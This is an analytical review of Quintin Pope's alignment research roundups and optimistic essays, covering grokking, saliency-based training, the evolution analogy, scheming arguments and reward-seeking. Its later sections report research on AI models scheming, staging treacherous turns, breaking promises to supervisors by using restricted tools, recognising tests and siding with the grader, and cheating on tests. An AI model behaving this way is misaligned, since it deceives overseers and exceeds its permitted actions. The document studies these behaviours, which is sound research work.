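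### Grokking

The late switch that Pope looked for does happen in other settings. Power and colleagues, who named it grokking, trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 50 = 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trains on only some of them. It soon gets those right but does badly on the rest. Much later in training, it starts to get the others right too. Nanda and colleagues analyzed such a network and found that it had learned to turn numbers into waves and combine them with trigonometric identities, a method that works for every pair.

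Grokking often looks more sudden than it is. Graphs of it usually show training steps on a logarithmic axis, where the 90,000 steps from 10,000 to 100,000 take up the same space as the 90 steps from 10 to 100. Pope estimated that the "sudden" improvement in the best-known graph takes up between 80% and 95% of all training steps. Grokking can also be rapid, most often with weight decay.

Pope was once very excited about grokking as a minimal example of how networks generalise, but by the last roundup, in July 2023, thought it was probably a side effect of mediocre training setups. Pope changed views partly because of *Omnigrok*, which showed that limiting the size of the weights removes the delay in generalising on modular arithmetic, and that starting with unusually large weights creates a delay on handwritten digits. Pope concluded that digit classifiers don't normally grok because people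 have spent years tuning their training. Developers of an advanced AI would presumably tune its training too, so lessons from grokking might not carry over.

Pope had dismissed a paper that explained grokking by saying that networks learn different patterns at different speeds. Pope compared this to saying that bricks fall because it is in their nature. One of the paper's authors replied that the aim was to give a single description of grokking and double descent (test error that falls, rises and falls again), as one might go from "bricks fall" and "rocks fall" to "objects fall". That is a fair defence of the paper, but it leaves the speeds themselves unexplained.

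In an experiment of his own, Pope reported avoiding grokking completely by training without weight decay, at a low learning rate, on the whole training set at every step, and with 64-bit precision for the loss. The network never generalised. Another reader pointed out that the run lasted only 30,000 steps, and that generalising without explicit regularisation might take a million or more. Pope answered that using batches of 50 or a higher learning rate was enough to produce generalisation within 30,000 steps, but admitted that "slingshots" took longer.

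Slingshots are sudden spikes in the loss late in training, sometimes followed by better test accuracy. Pope attributed them to numerical errors that Adam amplifies, and thought they could help a network generalise by acting as a "poor man's gradient noise". In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) seem to say the opposite, that numerical errors prevent grokking. Once a network fits all its training data, it can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its scores, without changing any answer. Eventually the right answer's score leads the others by so much (about 16.6 in the standard 32-bit format) that the computer rounds its probability p to exactly 1, and the training signal for that answer, 1 − p, becomes zero.

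The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Higher precision only postpones the rounding. When Prieto's team trained on 40% of the sums without weight decay, the network failed to generalise even with 64-bit precision, which matches Pope's result. With more data it began to generalise, then stopped when the rounding set in, and 64-bit precision let it get further. But when the team replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly, the network grokked on 40% of the sums, still without weight decay or noise from small batches. So Pope's run doesn't show that a network needs regularisation to grok.

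Later work confirmed Pope's explanation of slingshots. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) eliminated the spikes by calculating only the loss in 64-bit precision. (Pope blamed underflow, meaning numbers too small to store, but the cause is small numbers that get lost when added to 1.) In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) find that whether the spikes help depends on what limits the size of the weights. In some networks without weight decay, a spike works like an accidental cut in the learning rate, which can be useful. With weight decay, the spikes slowed grokking and left test accuracy at 94% instead of 100%. In a network with neither safeguard, one spike cut accuracy from 61% to 23%, while a version with the rounding error fixed reached 85%.

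All this supports Pope's view that grokking depends heavily on the training setup. Varma and colleagues explained grokking by the smaller weights that general solutions need. They later moved on to other work, and one of them said studying grokking had been less useful for alignment than they had hoped. Pope made an exception for a study of grokking in artificial languages. In that study the network could learn either of two general rules, which is closer to the choice that matters in alignment than a choice between a rule and pure memorisation.

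### Training on explanations

The third roundup covered a more direct way to influence the choice. In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), people correct a network's reasons as well as its answers. The reasons usually take the form of a saliency map, which scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. *Right for the Right Reasons* computes these scores from the slope of the output with respect to the input. In slightly simplified form, it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

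L + λ Σᵢ Aᵢ (∂ log p/∂xᵢ)².

Here xᵢ is one part of the input, such as a pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Aᵢ is 1 where a person has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. In the chess book with the red arrows, someone would mark the arrows. Training would then penalize the network for reacting to them, which would push it toward learning chess.

But a slope only measures the effect of small changes. A network might ignore small changes in an arrow's colour and still depend on whether the arrow is there. The penalty would then be close to zero even though the network still relied on the arrow. Researchers call a saliency map faithful if it reflects what the network uses, and Pope considered unfaithful maps the main bottleneck in the field.

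Better results after training on explanations don't prove that the explanations worked, either. One paper in the roundup studied systems that answer questions about pictures. These systems had improved after training on maps of where people look, but random maps helped about as much. Pope's best guess was that a penalty based on any such map makes the network respond more smoothly to its input, whichever pixels the penalty covers.

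VisFIS, a later method for the same task, partly restored the case for human guidance. It trains the network to answer correctly from the important parts of a picture alone, to be uncertain when it sees only the unimportant parts, to ignore changes to those parts, and to match the human maps. Predictions were more accurate when explanations were both faithful and similar to human ones, but not when they were only similar. The study also found that common measures of being "right for the right reasons" didn't predict out-of-distribution accuracy after controlling for accuracy on familiar data. This is a problem for XIL, because Pope thought its gains appeared mostly out of distribution.

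Pope first looked for a saliency method that would be accurate for any network, but concluded after reading these papers that people should also train the network to fit the method. For example, they can hide the pixels with low saliency scores and train the network to give the same answer without them. Such methods often had the best results, although Pope found one set of gains in reinforcement learning suspiciously large.

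This can make the map more accurate, but rewarding a network for a map that people approve of can also make the map misleading. Work from 2026 suggests that training models against detectors of their internal activity may remove the unwanted behaviour or merely hide it from the detector. Pope's advice is therefore safe only with a separate check that the explanations are still faithful.

Pope proposed a test that could help with this. Researchers would label every feature that a network could use to do a task, then penalise the network for using any of them until the saliency method no longer detected their use. If the method is faithful, accuracy should collapse, because the network has no useful features left. If accuracy stays high, the network is still using the features and the method is failing to detect it.

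## Which of these results reappear in Pope's optimistic essays, and do they support them?

Pope's best-known essay, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, appeared in March 2023, between the fourth and fifth roundups. It responds claim by claim to an interview on the podcast *Bankless* in which Yudkowsky said AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%. He argued that Yudkowsky had not shown alignment to be impossible with current methods, partly because human values form through a fairly simple process that resembles deep learning. He did not propose a new method to solve the problems Yudkowsky described.

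Several findings from the roundups reappear in the essay: networks from separate training runs can be compatible enough to stitch together, transformers still work with neighbouring layers swapped, gradient descent favours simple functions, and a network's kernel changes during training to suit the task. Pope did not test the essay's arguments against the caveats in his own roundups, and those caveats weaken some of the arguments considerably.

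### Rockets and computer security

Yudkowsky often compares alignment to rocketry and computer security. Pope replied that neural networks tolerate changes that would wreck a rocket or a cipher. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a transformer does little harm, but a computer with its hard drive and processor swapped wouldn't start. Researchers can also join parts of two networks, which nobody can do with two rockets.

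They can also do arithmetic with a model's weights. If fine-tuning on task A changes the pretrained weights θ₀ to θ_A, the difference is called a task vector:

τ_A = θ_A − θ₀.

Adding two task vectors to the original weights, θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B, can produce a model that is good at both tasks, and subtracting τ_A makes the model worse at task A. Pope concluded that machine learning is so strange that people should distrust intuitions from other fields.

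These results are a good reason to doubt the rocket analogy, but they provide little evidence about whether a model's values would survive the same changes. Researchers usually judge such changes by ordinary test performance, which did not reveal how differently the 100 copies of BERT would generalise. Task vectors are also a favourable case, because the fine-tuned models all start from the same weights.

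Pope's second reason for rejecting the security comparison was that attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. An alignment technique that works 99% of the time doesn't face this problem, because the biases of gradient descent don't adapt to it. One objection is that a misaligned AI would itself be an opponent. Pope answered that this possibility doesn't make today's work adversarial, and that the aim should be to avoid creating a hostile intelligence.

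### How many kinds of mind?

Yudkowsky pictured the possible minds as a giant sphere, with all humans in one tiny part of it. Pope thought this picture badly misleading because few learning processes can produce a powerful mind, and the best AI systems and the brain both learn mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement. Developers also train AI mostly on human text. Pope expected minds to have little room left to differ once the learning process and the data are fixed.

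One of his two main examples was a method for stitching together models from different training runs. The other was *Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True*, whose team trained an ImageNet classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million weights. They set the weights to

w = w₀ + Pz.

Here w₀ is the starting point and z is the list of 40 adjustable numbers. The fixed matrix P determines how each of those numbers moves all the weights. Pope inferred that the set of "minds" this technique could produce has at most 40 dimensions. He acknowledged that ordinary training is much less restricted, but still expected the dimension to be tiny compared with the number of weights.

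To get P, the team first trained the network in the ordinary way, recorded its weights as they changed, and extracted the main directions of movement. The experiment therefore shows only that one run stays close to a narrow path, not that other runs would take the same path. Forty dimensions can also hold a great deal of variety. If each of the 40 coordinates had just two settings that mattered, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, and we can't tell from the number of dimensions whether treacherous minds are among them.

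The BERT experiment is the hardest result to reconcile with this argument, because the copies generalised differently despite sharing their pretrained weights and fine-tuning data. Pope also reads gradient starvation as a sign of a fair degree of path dependence, which fits poorly with the claim that the details of training matter little.

A toy experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) found much more variety. Zhong trained a language model with 2 billion weights 60 times, each time using the model's ratings of its own answers as the reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One resulting model claimed human-like feelings, another sounded like a Party loyalist, and another declared its own answer worth full marks. A reward without criteria encourages this kind of drift, so the experiment is weak evidence about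 ordinary training, but it shows that shared data and a shared starting point aren't enough to determine the result.

Pope has a reasonable defence. *My Objections* also cites a study in which researchers gave language models the same task data after different amounts of pretraining. The models with less pretraining relied on shallow heuristics and memorisation, while those with more learned broader rules. If that trend continues at larger scales, the kind of disagreement seen in BERT may be a weakness of small models. But that is uncertain, and the second roundup had warned that findings from toy settings often fail to carry over.

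### Simple solutions

Yudkowsky suggested that evolution finds simpler solutions than gradient descent because the genome carries so little information. Pope replied that gradient descent has a very strong bias toward simplicity, and that he saw no reason to expect either method to have a stronger one in a direct comparison.

The roundups mostly support the premise, but a simple solution can be a bad one. The networks in the fourth roundup that learned a straight line and memorised the exceptions had found a simple solution that would fail on new data. Similarly, "do whatever scores well" might be simpler than a full set of human values and fit the training data just as well. Pope pointed out in the same roundup that nobody knew how to rank functions by how much they incline a network towards deception. Without such a ranking, the simplicity bias supports neither optimism nor pessimism.

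### The argument about evolution

The argument that Pope most wanted Yudkowsky to answer doesn't depend on the roundups. Yudkowsky's main example of training gone wrong is human evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to care about other things, such as ice cream. Yudkowsky infers that training an AI on an objective doesn't necessarily make the AI care about it.

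Pope thinks this confuses two levels of learning. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, much as training code does for a network. It barely affects what the brain goes on to learn, which each generation has to learn again. SGD instead changes the weights, which store the learned behaviour. Evolution also couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI can have a concept of human values during training.

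On this view, ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs on different data. Modern humans eat ice cream, their brains reward them for it, and they learn to want more. This differs from the situation people worry about with AI, where one system is trained and then given unfamiliar inputs. Pope's practical lesson was to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this wouldn't be easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

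Pope's criticism of the evolution analogy seems right. But it removes one argument for pessimism without giving much support for optimism, because the same kind of failure happens without evolution. In the coin game, training acted directly on the agent's weights, and the trained agent could still run to the wrong place when someone moved the coin. This example fits the comparison Pope recommends, since it involves one trained system facing new inputs.

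### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky first responded that the essay was rather long and asked Pope for its strongest point. Pope chose the section on self-improvement, where he used the changing kernel to argue that current models become better learners as they train. He added that he would be most interested in a response on evolution.

Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had meant GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope added the correction to the essay but kept his conclusion, arguing that developers can already build systems that learn while in use, and mostly choose not to. He therefore saw no single missing improvement that would suddenly speed up progress. This version of the argument no longer uses the kernel result, because that result describes learning during training.

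Yudkowsky also objected that Pope had responded to an unscripted interview for a lay audience, and suggested he respond to an item from Yudkowsky's more careful "List of Lethalities" instead. Pope replied that he already had, in an earlier post where he disputed the use of evolution in item 16. The exchange clarified what Yudkowsky meant about GPT-4, but it didn't test Pope's main argument.

### The later essays

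Pope extended that argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its alignment doesn't survive. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities quickly surpassed those of anything evolution had produced before. Pope's explanation was that, for most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let humans keep and build on what earlier generations had learned, which led to enormous progress. What an AI model learns in training already accumulates in its weights, so Pope saw no similar untapped source of progress.

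Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objected that future systems might make a comparable jump by learning on their own, as humans did when they developed science without a teacher. Pope had acknowledged that AIs might speed up progress by doing AI research or by seeking out their own training data. He thought these routes differed from the human case, but that is narrower than a general argument against rapid change.

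Pope then wrote *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) with Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher. They put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%. One of their reasons was that developers can inspect and change every weight in a network, while nobody can do the same with a person's brain. Byrnes objected that much of the essay assumes future AI will resemble today's language models. The first roundup suggests another difficulty, which is that being able to change a network doesn't mean understanding it. ROME could change a fact by editing layers far from where causal tracing had placed it.

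*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), also by Belrose and Pope, disputes an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. According to that argument, a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, and only a few would make it behave well for the right reasons. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks almost never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. Networks do generalise, so the paper concludes that counting in this way must be unreliable.

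Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that this counts the wrong things, because many different settings of the weights can produce the same function, and simple functions take up a larger share of the possible settings. The work by Mingard's team in the first roundup favours Hubinger on this point. A counting argument can therefore work if it counts settings of the weights. But to support the case for scheming, it needs an estimate of how much of the weight space schemers take up. That estimate is still missing, and a long list of possible goals doesn't provide it. Belrose and Pope do succeed against the cruder version of the argument, which counts possible goals.

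Pope has also used spectral bias to argue against a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can safely stop. Such an AI would behave almost identically across a huge range of situations and then change abruptly. Pope regards this behavior as a high-frequency function, which networks learn slowly.

However, frequency depends on how the network represents its inputs. A rule whose output flips unpredictably from one text to another may become a single smooth step once the network has a feature for "nobody can stop me now", and real networks do learn new features during training. Spectral bias may make a treacherous turn harder to learn from scratch, but it offers much less protection in a model that already represents its situation.

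### Do models learn to seek reward?

Pope's boldest claim in *My Objections* is that training a network on an objective "almost never" gives it the goal of maximising that objective. For example, he doesn't think GPT models want to predict text, even though they are trained to do so. If a prompt tells a model that it can influence its future training texts, it doesn't simply choose the most predictable ones. He added that people's brains learn to predict what they see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make prediction easier. After comments from Nate Showell and Daniel Filan, he conceded that he had overclaimed about humans, who may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings, but he kept the broader claim.

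The most direct test so far concerns reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

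Asking the model wouldn't settle this, because it might recognise a test. Instead, the team fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature f while another party, D, prefers the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. With G for the grader, the measure is

gap = rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't.

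A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. On harmless coding-style choices, this gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

The team then tried a choice that matters more. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of breaking the promise:

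| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to the model's rate before it read any documents, so most of the large gap comes from the other belief, which made the model honest. That isn't very reassuring, since the model's honesty seems to have depended on who it believed was rewarding it.

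To check the method, the team trained three models to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests also showed a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This counts against "almost never" as a forecast about reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence against the mechanism Pope had in mind. Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader affect behaviour on particular kinds of task, and they note that a model may seek reward in some contexts and not in others. That is compatible with shard theory, because thinking about the grader could itself be a habit that reward strengthened. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, and it doesn't test Pope's claim about text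 prediction.

It is stronger evidence against the claim that alignment has no adversary. In some of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model recognised the choice between grader and user as a test and sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that. An evaluation of such a model can be misleading even if no one attacks the model from outside.

Some evidence also supports Pope. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Separately, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic conversations, and reported that the improvements carried over to unfamiliar tests and persisted under adversarial pressure. That is roughly what Pope would expect from rewarding good actions.

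These findings can all be right if reward-seeking spreads only under certain conditions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning can amplify a trait that the reward doesn't target. Their mathematics recovers the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

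Here z measures the trait in each answer, w is the weight that selection gives the answer, and w̄ is the average weight. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If selection is proportional to success, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 and the average weight is 0.52, so the share rises by about 3 percentage points, to 23%. If both kinds of answer succeed equally often, the share doesn't rise. In tests on language models, the team's estimates closely tracked the actual changes.

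This is compatible with Pope's view that reward strengthens whatever thinking preceded it, but it shows why that view isn't automatically comforting. A model could learn a separate trick for each task and never think about the grader. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, allows for this but also suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as tasks become more varied, because one general strategy can then improve across all of them at once. The toy model treats each answer as either reward-seeking or not and ignores much of the overlap between the skills behind the two kinds of answer, so it is better for generating hypotheses than for forecasting.

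If the toy model is right about variety, differences in how varied their training was might explain why o3 showed the effect and Olmo didn't, though that needs a direct test. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for quantifying such training pressures, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

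Pope's narrow claim could also be true without removing the danger. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward is only one of several closely related things a model might come to want, and that some of the others are at least as plausible. A model that wanted one of those would not have the goal of maximising its training objective, but it could still behave well only as long as doing so helped it get what it wanted.
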